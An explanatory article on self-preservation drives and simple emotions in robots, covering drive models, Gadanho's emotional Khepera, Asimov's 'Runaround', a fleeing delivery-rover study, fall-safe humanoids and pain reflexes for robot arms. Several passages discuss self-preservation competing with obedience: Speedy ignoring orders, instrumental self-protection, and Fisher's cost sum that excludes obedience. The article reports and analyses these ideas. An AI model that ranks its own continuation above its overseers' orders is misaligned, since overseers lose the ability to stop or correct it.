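# Self-preservation drives and simple emotions in robots: why designers build them and what they imply

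## What drives and simple emotions mean in a machine

Some robots and software agents have mechanisms that protect them from damage or loss of power, and some have internal signals that serve some of the functions of hunger, pain, fear or curiosity in an animal. Engineers have built such machines since the late 1940s. The most familiar is the robot vacuum cleaner, which stops cleaning when its battery runs low, finds its charging station and docks. In *Is your robot afraid of dying*, the Edinburgh computer scientist Robert Fisher is fairly confident that his own vacuum cleaner has no fear of death. He sees "a simple pragmatic return to its recharging station" and no panic.

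A basic model has a battery reading, a threshold and a routine that takes over when the reading falls below the threshold. It has no forecast of what an empty battery would lead to, no signal that makes it more careful near stairs when power is low, no way to learn from running out of power, and no mechanism for resisting being switched off. Other machines have one or more of these parts, and researchers have fairly settled terms for them.

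### Terms

The examples in the table imagine a much more elaborate vacuum cleaner than the ones in shops.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | An internal quantity that pushes a machine to act when it leaves its desired range | Charge drops to 15 per cent and the cleaner heads for the dock |
| Homeostasis | Keeping internal quantities such as energy or temperature near set values | The cleaner slows down when its motor overheats |
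| Reflex | A fixed, fast reaction to a sensor reading that bypasses planning | The bumper touches a chair leg and the wheels reverse |
| Simple emotion | An internal signal that changes behaviour as fear, pain or curiosity does in animals, with no claim that the machine feels it | After several collisions a "fear" value rises and the cleaner drives slowly for some minutes |
| Reward | The number that a learning agent's training pushes it to collect as much of as it can over time | One point per gram of dust |
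| Intrinsic reward | Reward that comes from the agent's own state or predictions, not from success at the task | A bonus for entering a room that is not yet on its map |
| Policy | The rule, usually learned, by which an agent chooses its next action | With half a charge and carpet ahead, keep going |

Researchers do not always distinguish drives from emotions. The roboticist Arkin, for example, lists both hunger and fear as motivational drives. Psychologists also disagree about what an emotion is. *Basic emotions and adaptation. A computational and evolutionary model* (Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition in which an emotion is an adaptive state that does not require awareness and may or may not have a subjective side, depending on the species and the situation. This definition suits engineers because they can build a fear signal and measure its effects without settling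 whether the machine feels anything.

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), the standard survey of the field, defines a drive as the gap between an internal quantity *h* and its set point *h\**, written |*h\** − *h*|. The overall drive is a weighted sum of these gaps. Suppose a robot's battery should be at 100 but is at 30, while its motor should run at 40 degrees but runs at 50. The gaps are 70 and 10. With equal weights, charging comes first. If the designer gives the temperature gap a weight of 8 and the battery gap a weight of 1, cooling comes first, by 80 to 70. As the robot charges, the battery gap shrinks and another need takes priority. Engineers like this arrangement because the robot can switch between goals without a timetable. Some designs also adjust the weights during operation, so that a resource that is hard to find gets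 priority earlier. A learning robot can also receive reward whenever the overall drive falls.

Reward and policy belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent looks for the policy that brings the largest expected total of reward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ sets how much less: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value. Many of the robots in this literature use a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

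*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

*r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term measures surprise. It is positive when things turn out better than the old estimate and negative when they turn out worse. Several designers have used it directly as a signal of happiness or unhappiness.

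Moerland and colleagues call a reward for food or charge extrinsic because it depends on something in the outside world, even though the robot's own energy level decides how much the food is worth. They reserve "intrinsic" for quantities such as novelty, which an agent can compute anywhere from its own history. In the table, "intrinsic" has a broader meaning that covers both.

Self-preservation also comes in two forms. It is built-in when designers put the avoidance of damage or loss directly into a machine's rules, penalties or rewards, as the makers of the vacuum cleaner did. It is instrumental when it arises only because a machine must keep running to reach some other goal. A delivery robot rewarded only for delivering parcels may learn to recharge because it can't deliver them with a flat battery. Some writers argue that almost any goal gives a capable machine an instrumental reason to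 protect itself.

### Early machines

The British neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built light-seeking "tortoises" in the late 1940s. Each was a small three-wheeled robot with a light sensor, a contact that closed when its shell hit something, and two vacuum tubes. With a full battery, a tortoise approached moderate light and turned away from bright light. As the battery ran down, the light circuit became less sensitive, so the bright lamp in the charging hutch stopped repelling the robot and it drove in. The robot returned to charge without a separate rule for hunger, because the falling voltage changed how light affected its steering.

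The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built his homeostat, a stationary device, in the same period. Its four electrical units fed current to one another, and each had a pivoting magnet whose position represented one variable. If a disturbance pushed a magnet out of its permitted range, a switch changed that unit's connections at random until the system settled. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, credit the device with "some self-restoring stability". Ashby had shown that a machine can return to safe values without instructions for doing so.

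In 1962 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a "fungus eater", a robot that mines uranium ore on a distant planet and runs on the fungi that grow there. Every trip for ore uses energy, and if the robot misjudges the distance to more fungi, it runs out and stops permanently. Toda used this thought experiment to ask what a creature needs to live alone in such a place. His answer came to include something like emotions, because a robot with limited time and knowledge cannot work out every decision from scratch.

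In 1967 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that a planner with several goals that works on one thing at a time needs a way to drop its current task when a more urgent need comes up. For example, someone working out a route while crossing the road has to stop when a car horn sounds. Simon proposed that people do this through emotion, in which a process running alongside the planning detects the urgent event, interrupts the current task, and puts another goal in charge. Thirty years later, two researchers in Edinburgh built a version of his idea.

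### Gadanho and Hallam's hungry robot

In *Exploring the Role of Emotions in Autonomous Robot Learning* (1998), Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam seek a strong form of robot autonomy. They distinguish self-motivation from "mere automaticity" and ask whether emotions could help make a robot self-motivated. They worked with a simulated Khepera, a small robot with two wheel motors and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and light. Gadanho describes the task in *Emotional and Cognitive Adaptation in Real Environments*. The robot lives in a maze where lights serve as energy sources, and it has to keep up its energy, avoid collisions and keep moving. It can run one of three ready-made behaviours (avoid obstacles, seek light, follow walls) and has to learn when to use each.

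These goals conflict by design. To release energy, the robot must bump into a light and then quickly turn its back to it, because only its rear sensors take in charge. A robot that always avoided collisions would run out of energy.

The robot's four emotions depend mainly on four internal quantities, each ranging from 0 to 1. As Moerland and colleagues summarise them, hunger rises while the robot goes without energy, pain rises with collisions, restlessness rises when the robot makes no progress, and temperature rises with heavy use of the motors. Gadanho found the weight of each quantity in each emotion by experiment. The main weights in her 1999 version were as follows.

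| | Hunger | Pain | Restlessness | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sadness | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Fear | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Anger | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Each sum also includes a few other inputs, such as one for charging, and, for some emotions, a small constant. An emotion becomes active above 0.2, and the strongest active emotion dominates.

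If a well-charged robot has a moderate collision that raises pain to 0.5 while everything else is at zero, fear is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and dominates. If the battery is empty, hunger is 1 and the same collision produces a fear of only 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15, which is too low to count as active. Sadness dominates instead, at 0.7 minus a constant 0.1, or 0.6. Because fear is inactive, the robot can keep moving towards the light.

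The signals also last, because each active emotion raises a set of "hormone" values that feed back into hunger, pain and the rest. These values build up fast and fade slowly, taking about 170 time steps to fall by half when nothing sustains them. Some pain, and with it some fear, therefore remains for a while after the robot has freed itself from a wall, whereas a reflex would have ended with the contact.

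Gadanho (2003), in *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task*, explains why the robot was given emotions, citing Simon among her reasons. In the grid worlds of textbook reinforcement learning, each move to a new square is an obvious time to decide again, but a robot in continuous space has no such cue. It gets nothing done if it switches behaviour too soon, and it may be stuck against a wall if it switches too late. In Gadanho and Hallam's design, the emotional state supplied the reward at each step, and a marked change in that state made the robot stop and choose again.

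In *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control* (1999), Gadanho and Hallam compared this emotional trigger with more traditional ways of spotting the important moments and found that it made learning more efficient. In an earlier foraging experiment, emotions did not work as a direct source of reward, though they looked promising as a way to adjust the learning system's settings. Pacella and colleagues object that the designers defined the emotions in advance, as separate nodes in the network, so the experiments could not show emotional behaviour emerging by itself. The objection is fair, but Gadanho and Hallam were asking only whether such signals are useful.

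In her 2003 system, Gadanho replaced the four named emotions with plain variables, each with a target range. Once a variable had left its target state, it had to return to its best values before it counted as recovered. Without that rule, a robot vacuum cleaner would leave its dock at 16 per cent charge and be back within minutes. Changes of state, and predictions of such changes, now triggered the robot's decisions. Gadanho reports that the new system performed about as well as the old one. The robot seems to have benefited from tracking its own needs and reacting when they changed, and the names "fear" and "sadness" were a convenient way to describe this.

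Researchers also use the names of emotions inconsistently. Moerland and colleagues found 52 papers that combine emotion with reinforcement learning, and the meaning of "fear" varies between them. It comes from pain in Gadanho and Hallam's robot, from low energy and distance from home in another, and from pain together with novelty in a third. Other designers define it as the worst estimate the agent ever held for an action, or as a drop in expected reward that the agent finds by simulating a few steps ahead. The signal's effects vary as much. It may alter the reward, the description of the situation, the speed of learning or the choice of action, and in some robots it only drives a display for people to look at. Many of the papers leave out exactly how inputs are connected to emotions, so their results are hard to reproduce. A claim that a robot "has fear" therefore means little without a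 description of what raises the signal and what the signal changes.

Designers have four main reasons for giving robots self-preservation drives and simple emotions. Robots cost money, and Fisher points out that a machine with no reflexes and no tendency to seek repairs will suffer avoidable damage from collisions, heat and electrical faults. Internal signals can help an agent learn faster, as they did in Gadanho and Hallam's maze. A robot that shows something like an emotion lets people see what state it is in, and may win their sympathy. Finally, Man and Damasio argue that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have its own goal of keeping itself going, whereas today's machines pursue only goals that people have set.

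## Expensive robots: Asimov's Third Law and a delivery rover that flees

The simplest reason to make a robot protect itself is the price of replacing it. Protection has a price too, because a robot that retreats or hides has stopped working. It pays when the loss it prevents is larger than the work it interrupts. Suppose retreating lowers the chance of damage by *p*, the damage would cost *L*, and the interruption costs *C*. The robot should then retreat when

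*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a delivery robot worth £5,000 is making a delivery worth £10. If the road ahead carries a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, turning back saves £50 on average and costs £10. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, turning back saves only £5, so the robot should carry on. This calculation is easy, but designers have had more trouble giving a robot a good estimate of that chance and a way to retreat that doesn't make matters worse.

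### Asimov's "Runaround"

An early account of this trouble comes from science fiction. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, puts two engineers, Powell and Donovan, on Mercury with a robot called Speedy that is "as expensive as a battleship". The story was the first to set out all three of his Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
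3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov credited the laws to his editor, John W. Campbell, who thought they were already implicit in the earlier robot stories. HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) includes a recording in which Asimov says the reason for the Third Law is that a robot is "an expensive piece of equipment".

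In the story, the equipment that shields the two engineers from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends the robot Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and its radio signal shows it circling the pool. When the engineers ride out and call to it, the robot recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs off.

Powell works out that the makers had strengthened the Third Law in this model because it was expensive, and that the Second Law was acting weakly because Donovan had given the order casually. Near the pool, volcanic gas containing carbon monoxide corrodes the iron in the robot's body, and the danger grows as the robot gets closer. At a certain distance, the two laws cancel out.

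The story gives no figures, but suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 20/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the pool. At *r* = 10 the push is 2, so the robot advances. At *r* = 4 the push is 5, so it backs off. At *r* = 5 the two are equal, but the robot can still move sideways, which takes it round the pool in a circle. If a weaker Third Law reduced the push to 8/*r*, the robot would come in to *r* = 2. A firmer order with a pull of 10 would also bring it to *r* = 2 against the original push of 20/*r*.

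Donovan first tries to drive the robot out of its circle by adding to the danger. He and Powell have jars of oxalic acid thrown behind it, and the hot ground turns the acid into more carbon monoxide. In the example, this might raise the push to 28/*r* and move the balance out to *r* = 7. Speedy backs away but drifts in again as the gas clears. Powell then walks out into sunlight that will kill him within minutes. The First Law overrides the other two, so Speedy carries him to safety. Afterwards the engineers send the robot to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in 42 minutes.

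Speedy's makers strengthened its self-preservation drive to protect their investment, but the drive did not keep it safe. By the time the engineers return with the acid, Speedy is limping after hours in thin corrosive gas. A quick dash to the pool or a full retreat might have done less damage. The drive also weakened obedience, so customers could neither use the robot nor recall it. The laws as worded put obedience first, and under a strict ranking Speedy would have gone straight to the pool however strong the danger. But Asimov's robots have brains that add up competing "potentials", so a strong Third Law can balance a weak order.

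### A rover chased by a drone

Seventy-five years later, a simulated robot got stuck in a similar way in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, by Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017). They start from the cost argument that delivery robots and their loads are valuable, and people may steal or vandalise them. The threats they list range from harassment by children or animals, which they rate as a low risk, to theft, which they rate as high. Researchers had already studied harassment by children in other papers, including *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, by Brščić and colleagues (2015).

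Chiu and colleagues took their defences from animals. A rover can flee or take refuge. It can also shut down for a while, as some animals feign death, or drop its parcel and run, as a lizard sheds its tail. For their experiment they programmed three behaviours:

- **Fleeing:** the rover drives to its delivery point at double speed.
- **Zigzag fleeing:** the rover makes for a series of randomly angled points that lead away from the pursuer.
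- **Refuge:** the rover drives to a fixed hiding place.

The pursuer is a drone that flies at half a metre per second, the same as the rover's normal speed, and catches the rover if it gets within 15 centimetres. The rover chooses its behaviour from a risk score made of four factors, each with a weight of 0.25:

risk = 0.25 × (distance + sound + speed + battery)

The distance factor measures whether the drone is coming closer. Once a second, the rover computes a closeness value *s* = 100/*d*, where *d* is the distance in metres. It then takes five readings and calculates their trend with this formula, in which *t* is the time and a bar marks an average:

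trend = Σ(*s* − *s̄*)(*t* − *t̄*) / Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²

The distance factor is 1/14 of the trend if the trend is rising, and zero if it is falling. The sound factor works the same way, but uses 60/*d* instead of 100/*d* and a multiplier of 1/8. Because the simulation calculates sound from distance, these two factors carry the same information. The speed factor follows changes in the closing speed, and the battery factor is the share of charge used.

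Suppose a minute has passed and the rover has used a tenth of its charge. Over the five readings, the drone has approached from 10 metres away to 8 at a steady half metre per second. The table compares this case with a drone that approaches at half that speed and also ends up 8 metres away. The speed factor is set to zero because the closing speed is constant.

| | Closing at 0.5 m/s | Closing at 0.25 m/s |
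|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Sound | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Speed | 0 | 0 |
| Battery | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk score | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The rover flees at 0.2, so it would flee from the slow drone and ignore the fast one. This happens because the printed formula divides by the spread of the closeness values instead of the spread of the times, as the usual slope formula does. The less the closeness values change, the smaller their spread and the larger the result. With the usual formula, the faster drone scores higher, as it should.

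The other two thresholds are also odd. Zigzag fleeing starts at a score of 30 and refuge-seeking at 40, yet Chiu and colleagues describe each factor as scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Four such factors with weights of 0.25 can't add up to more than 1, so neither behaviour should start. But with a drone that never stopped chasing, zigzag fleeing started in 59 of 150 runs and refuge-seeking in 25. The printed formula may explain this, because it gives a score of about 35 for a drone 10 metres away that approaches at two millimetres per second. If the simulation used that formula, nearly steady readings could have set off the most drastic responses.

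Chiu and colleagues generated 150 sets of starting positions for the rover, the drone, the refuge and the delivery point. They ran each set with all three behaviours, with fleeing only, and with no protection. They used both a persistent drone with unlimited battery and a cautious one that gave up in time to fly home.

| Runs out of 150 | All behaviours | Fleeing only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent drone: delivered | 116 | 138 | 138 |
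| Persistent drone: caught | 32 | 12 | 11 |
| Persistent drone: neither | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cautious drone: delivered | 143 | 145 | 145 |
| Cautious drone: caught | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Cautious drone: neither | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Against the persistent drone, the full set of protective behaviours nearly tripled the number of captures. In runs matched by starting position, 8 of the 11 rovers that the drone had caught without protection now reached their goal, but the drone caught 29 of the 138 that had got through without it. Because the drone caught unprotected rovers in only about 7 per cent of runs, the protective behaviours had far more chances to do harm than to help.

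Some of the harm occurred because the route to the refuge sometimes led towards the drone. The rest came from a cycle. When the drone approached, the risk score rose and the rover turned towards its refuge. Once the gap stopped shrinking, the distance and sound factors fell to zero, so the rover turned back towards its delivery point even if the drone was still close behind. The gap then shrank again, which restarted the cycle. Some rovers went back and forth over the same stretch of ground while the drone caught up. Speedy's circling has the same basic cause, since retreating weakens the signal that made each robot retreat.

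The full-recovery rule in Gadanho's 2003 robot might have helped by keeping the rover in its refuge until the drone had gone, instead of letting it leave as soon as the drone stopped gaining on it.

Chiu and colleagues still conclude that their study shows the value of self-preservation. Their main evidence is that the protected rovers often finished further from the drone. Rovers that only fled finished further away in 114 of 138 runs against the persistent drone. The extra distance could matter if the chase went on, but it is of little use to a delivery company, because fleeing produced no more deliveries than doing nothing. The differences in captures between fleeing and no protection (12 against 11, and 2 against 5) are too small to show whether fleeing prevents captures. Chiu and colleagues call the results mixed and accept that protective behaviours need to do better than "doing nothing".

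### Ranking or weighing

Speedy and the rover both got stuck because self-protection competed with the task on roughly equal terms. A designer can instead rank self-protection below the task. Asimov's laws, taken as written, do this strictly, so self-protection can never justify disobeying an order or letting a person come to harm, however large the loss to the machine.

Another problem with strict ranking is that even a tiny risk to a person outweighs the certain destruction of the robot. A rover driving on a pavement always has some small chance of bumping into somebody, so the rule would forbid it to flee a vandal who was smashing it with a hammer, or even to leave the depot to make deliveries.

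Fisher calls the laws "an excellent plot device" but thinks they would be hard to guarantee in practice. A software fault could disable the conditions attached to the Third Law and leave the self-protection running without its limits. An intelligent machine might also reason its way around them. He still wants limits on what a machine may do to preserve itself, and he proposes to build them into a weighted sum of costs:

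κ₁φ₁ + κ₂φ₂ + κ₃φ₃

Here φ₁ is the harm an action does to the health of the people it affects, φ₂ is the harm to their wider well-being, including their property, φ₃ is the harm to the machine's mind, and the κs are weights. Fisher leaves the machine's body out of the sum because he considers it only modestly valuable. A machine with a good backup can lose its body and continue in another.

Fisher wants the machine to choose an action that "does not decrease this overall cost". This looks like a slip for "does not increase", since the terms are costs. He deliberately does not require every action to make things better, because a machine could then never pursue its own business, and he fears a society full of "suffocating" helpers. When every option does some harm, the natural choice is the option with the lowest total cost.

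The machine's choice then depends heavily on the weights. Suppose it can either save itself by doing 1 unit of harm to a person, or spare the person and lose 5 units itself. Let human harm have a weight of 1, and leave out the social term.

| Weight on the machine | Cost of saving itself | Cost of sparing the person | Lower-cost choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | Spare the person |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | Save itself |

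The choice flips at a weight of 0.2, even though the situation is otherwise the same. Somebody might raise that weight for the same reason that Speedy's makers strengthened the Third Law. Fisher recognises that the costs must be set "appropriately" to keep the machine from sacrificing a human life to protect itself. He still sees an advantage in using numbers, because engineers can start with a few simple costs, as they do for self-driving cars, and add others as new situations come up. His sum leaves out obedience, which he regards as a form of "speciesism", so an order to stop counts only through its effects on people and on the machine.

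Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, rewrote the Third Law. In their version, a robot should have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as the way it does so lets control pass smoothly to people or other machines. Their First Law makes the people who deploy a robot responsible for its safety, and their Second Law requires the robot to respond to people according to their roles.

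Murphy and Woods had remotely operated robots in mind, such as those that bomb squads use. The operator sees the scene through a camera, often with a delay, and may be tired or under stress, so leaving every protective movement to that person is risky. Engineers have been able to build "guarded motion" since the 1960s, in which a person drives but the software refuses a dangerous move unless the driver explicitly insists. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner already detects stairs, while many far more expensive robots have no such protection. They attribute this to the price of extra sensors and to buyers who are too confident that nothing will go wrong.

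Guarded motion avoids Speedy's problem because the operator can overrule it. Murphy and Woods allow exceptions, since a robot might need to ignore certain commands when there is too little time for a human to react, as some aircraft already do with their pilots' commands. They want designers to identify such situations in advance and plan how control will pass between the operator and the robot.

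### Robots that can afford to be lost

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that armed robots do not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all". A soldier who isn't sure whether the figure in a doorway is an enemy may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait until it has identified the target, and its commander can sacrifice it without hesitation. Arkin expects such robots to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, partly because they would have no fear or anger to cloud their judgement.

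Arkin's evidence concerns human failings. He cites a 2006 survey in which about one in ten American soldiers and marines serving in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants. The survey linked this to anger, mental health problems and heavy combat, so it provides little evidence of how often fear for their own lives leads soldiers to shoot the wrong person. A robot without self-preservation would still have to distinguish combatants from civilians, which Arkin lists among the "daunting problems remaining". Price could also weaken his argument, because the more an armed robot costs, the more reason its owner has to restore the drive.

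Designers have no such reason to make cheap drones protect themselves. Armed forces now buy some drones that are cheap enough to lose and others that destroy themselves by flying into their targets. If a drone costs £500 and its mission is worth £1,000 to its owner, even certain destruction is no reason to turn back. Sensors and software for avoiding threats would only raise the price of each drone.

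### Humanoids that learn to fall

Humanoids are among the more expensive robots, and they can fall over. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that full-scale models weigh between 30 and 80 kilograms and that one uncontrolled fall can disable the whole machine. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles, recommends that humanoids be able to detect a coming fall and "tuck and roll", or lock their joints with brakes if the power fails.

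Meng and colleagues added two networks without changing the robot's walking software. The first, a small neural network, monitors the robot's posture and movement for signs of a fall. When it predicts that a fall is unavoidable, the second network takes over and controls how the robot lands. The second network is inactive until then, so the protection disrupts the robot's work only when there is a false alarm.

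Deciding when a stumble becomes a fall was the hard part. Meng and colleagues simulated more than 80,000 stumbles and falls, with causes such as pushes, slips, faulty sensors and delayed signals. To train the detector, they labelled the first two-thirds of a fall as safe and the last fifth of a second before impact as falling, and left out the part in between, where the right label was unclear. The detector gave about 0.4 seconds of warning and raised a false alarm in 0.06 per cent of stable states.

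The landing network learned from penalties for heavy impacts and overloaded joints. Meng and colleagues set the penalties by how much each body part costs to replace and how essential it is to the robot. The head and hands have a weight of 1,000, the shins and shoulders 1, and the torso, thighs and elbows 0.5, so a blow to the head counts 2,000 times as much as the same blow to a thigh. The robot learned to land on its elbows, flip its hands upwards and, in some falls, turn its waist 180 degrees, which no human could do.

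In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the system cut the peak contact force by 68.3 per cent and the peak torque on the joints by 78.4 per cent compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk all the way to the ground. It also reduced the share of falls in which the head or hands hit something from 99 per cent to 0.7 per cent. A fairer comparison is with a robot that lets its joints go slack when it detects a fall. The system's peak contact force was about 59 per cent lower than that of the slack robot, whose head or hands hit something in 56 per cent of falls. On a real Unitree G1, a widely used research humanoid, the peak impulse (force multiplied by time) was 22.1 per cent lower than with slack joints, close to the 18 per cent drop on a similar measure in simulation. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although Meng and colleagues note that stairs and ledges often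 cause the worst damage.

A person who falls may sacrifice a wrist to save the head. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this strategy suits a commercial robot badly, because any broken part stops its work until someone repairs it. They first rewarded the robot for bracing itself with its arms. It learned to push its arms straight into the ground, which would probably have broken them. They then penalised damage, through impact forces and strain on the joints, and left the robot to find its own method. It learned to bend each arm into a triangle that spreads the load across several joints.

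In their simulated tests, this method produced the lowest contact forces of the four, though it strained the joints slightly more than holding a fixed pose. The robot's ordinary walking software produced higher contact forces than the fixed pose, so a controller that continues its normal task after that task has become impossible can be worse than no reaction at all.

Other groups are working on the remaining problems. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to prevent falls, soften those it can't prevent and get the robot back on its feet. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision so the robot can adapt to different terrain. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes padding for the robot and a policy that turns its body so the padded parts land first. The robot fell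 repeatedly without structural damage.

The most direct test of how much work a robot loses by protecting itself comes from a humanoid that does somersaults. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave it three policies: complete the flip, abandon it and land on its feet, or fall while protecting its head and hands. Fifty times a second, two predictors estimate whether the robot can avoid a fall in the next second if it continues and if it aborts. The system uses the first policy on this list that still looks safe. Within a single flip it can only move down the list, so it can't swing back and forth as the rover did.

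Ju and colleagues tested the system in simulation with strong random disturbances.

| | Flips completed | Head hits something |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 62.1% | 27.7% |
| Three policies, chosen in order | 59.6% | 1.6% |
| One policy, damage subtracted from the reward | 61.9% | 24.0% |

Over 1,000 attempts, protection results in 25 fewer completed flips and 261 fewer blows to the head. By the rule at the start of this section, protection is worthwhile if preventing a blow to the head is worth more than about a tenth of a completed flip, as it surely is when the head is full of cameras. The humanoid also had more to gain from protection than the rover did. Without protection, the humanoid fell in 38 per cent of attempts, while the drone caught the rover in 7 per cent of runs.

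The last row of the table is a modern version of Fisher's weighted sum. The robot receives the reward for the flip minus a weight times the damage. Ju and colleagues tried eight weights, from 0 to 30, and the table shows the best. When they trained a policy with this reward from scratch, the robot cut the flip short or did not attempt it. When they started from a policy that could already flip, the robot kept flipping but protected its head only slightly better than before.

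This is some evidence for ranking over weighing, but the comparison isn't clean, because the three-policy system also had separate networks for each skill and predictors that triggered the switches between them. Ju and colleagues trained other single networks to copy an ideal version of the system. The one that protected the head best still hit it in 10.1 per cent of attempts and completed fewer flips. It had learned much more about how to fall than about when to give up the flip. Keeping that decision separate seems to have mattered at least as much as the ranking.

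On a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, the policy in control at the end achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials. In separate tests, when operators triggered the abort by hand mid-flip, the robot landed on its feet in 17 of 19 attempts. Ju and colleagues suggest using the same mechanism when an operator asks the robot to stop. Cutting the power in mid-air would bring the robot down on its head, so in this case self-protection makes it easier to stop the robot safely.

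## Artificial pain: skin and reflexes that limit damage

The detector in *SafeFall* gave a humanoid about 0.4 seconds to prepare for hitting the ground. A robot arm that runs into the edge of a shelf usually gets no signal until contact, so the damage depends on how soon the arm stops or pulls back.

In most robots, according to The Debrief's *Robots with Feelings*, the sensors send their data to a central processor, which compares the data with its program, selects a response and sends it across the robot's network to a motor. The motor's electronics then have to decode the command before anything moves. Suppose an arm has padding 2 centimetres thick and an object hits it at half a metre per second. If nothing slows the object, it will go through the padding in 40 milliseconds. A response that starts after 50 milliseconds is too late, but one that starts after 5 milliseconds begins when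 the object has pressed in only 2.5 millimetres.

A reflex shortens the route a signal takes from sensing to movement. When someone touches a hot pan, the signal goes to the spinal cord, which makes the muscles pull the hand away. The person notices only after the hand has begun to move. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, copied this by building fixed reactions into an arm's control software, so the arm does not wait for a new plan. A team in Hong Kong later built the reaction into the skin, so the signal does not pass through the central computer.

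A shorter route doesn't make a slow sensor respond faster. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a doctoral thesis from the Hong Kong team, describes a different soft skin with a response time of 127 milliseconds. In the example above, the object would get through the padding long before that sensor had fully responded.

### A nervous system for a robot arm

Kuehn and Haddadin observed that roboticists had worked hard to protect people from robots but had done little to protect the robots. In most early designs, a single force sensor set off a preset movement. Kuehn and Haddadin wanted a reaction that varied with the threat, so they designed a virtual tissue 2 centimetres thick and filled with simulated nerve cells. The tissue has three layers, like human skin, and the cells are slightly denser in the deeper layers.

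Each cell is idle until something presses on it. It then fires a pulse of fixed size and rests briefly before it can fire again. Because all the pulses are alike, the strength of a contact shows up in the number of cells that it activates. When an object of radius *R* sinks to a depth δ in the top layer, that number is

*N* = ρπδ(2*R*δ − δ²)

where ρ is the density of cells, set at 10 million per cubic metre. An object with a radius of 10 centimetres activates about 6 cells at a depth of 1 millimetre and about 25 at 2 millimetres. The signal therefore grows much faster than the depth, and a deep contact stands out clearly from a light touch.

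The model produces four signals, for depth, speed of penetration, pressure and repetition. Studies link human pain to depth, pressure and repetition, and Kuehn and Haddadin added speed because a fast impact is more dangerous. The software compares the pressure signal with three thresholds to place each contact in one of four classes.

| Class | Reaction |
|---|---|
| No pain | Carry on with the task and compensate for the push |
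| Light pain | Retract smoothly, then return when the contact is over |
| Moderate pain | Retract faster and further, and return more slowly |
| Severe pain | Abandon the task and go slack |

The arm moves as if a spring connected each joint to a target position. The controller calculates

torque = stiffness × (target position − actual position) + reflex torque + terms for damping and gravity

Pressure shifts the arm's target position away from the object. Deeper and faster contact adds reflex torque, and repeated contact raises the spring's stiffness, so the arm reacts faster to a burst of blows. In severe pain, the spring and the reflex torque disappear. The motors then only hold up the arm's weight and damp its movement, and the arm does not resume work until a person intervenes. This fits Murphy and Woods's rule that a robot may protect itself as long as control passes smoothly to people.

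The design also has a safeguard that the fleeing rover lacked. Once the arm enters a pain class, it cannot drop to a milder one until it has fully recovered, and recovery takes longer after worse pain. This keeps the arm from changing its behaviour every time the pressure dips.

For a physical test, Kuehn and Haddadin fitted a BioTac sensor to the tip of a KUKA LWR4+, a light arm with seven joints. The sensor's pressure, vibration and temperature readings replaced the virtual nerve signals. A person then pressed on the sensor with a finger. For the same pressure reading, the settings made the target move one and a half times as fast in moderate pain as in light pain. After a hard press, the arm went slack and stayed that way. They also added a reaction to heat. When the sensor lightly touched a plastic cup of nearly boiling water, the arm moved each joint by 5 degrees and waited 4 seconds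 before returning.

All the reactions worked as designed, but Kuehn and Haddadin did not run the same contacts on an arm without reflexes, so they could not measure how much damage the reflexes prevented. They also set the strength of the reactions for this arm by trial and error, and tested the depth and speed signals only in simulation. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* describes the work as "just the first step" towards a pain-based reflex controller, but says most robots could use such a controller.

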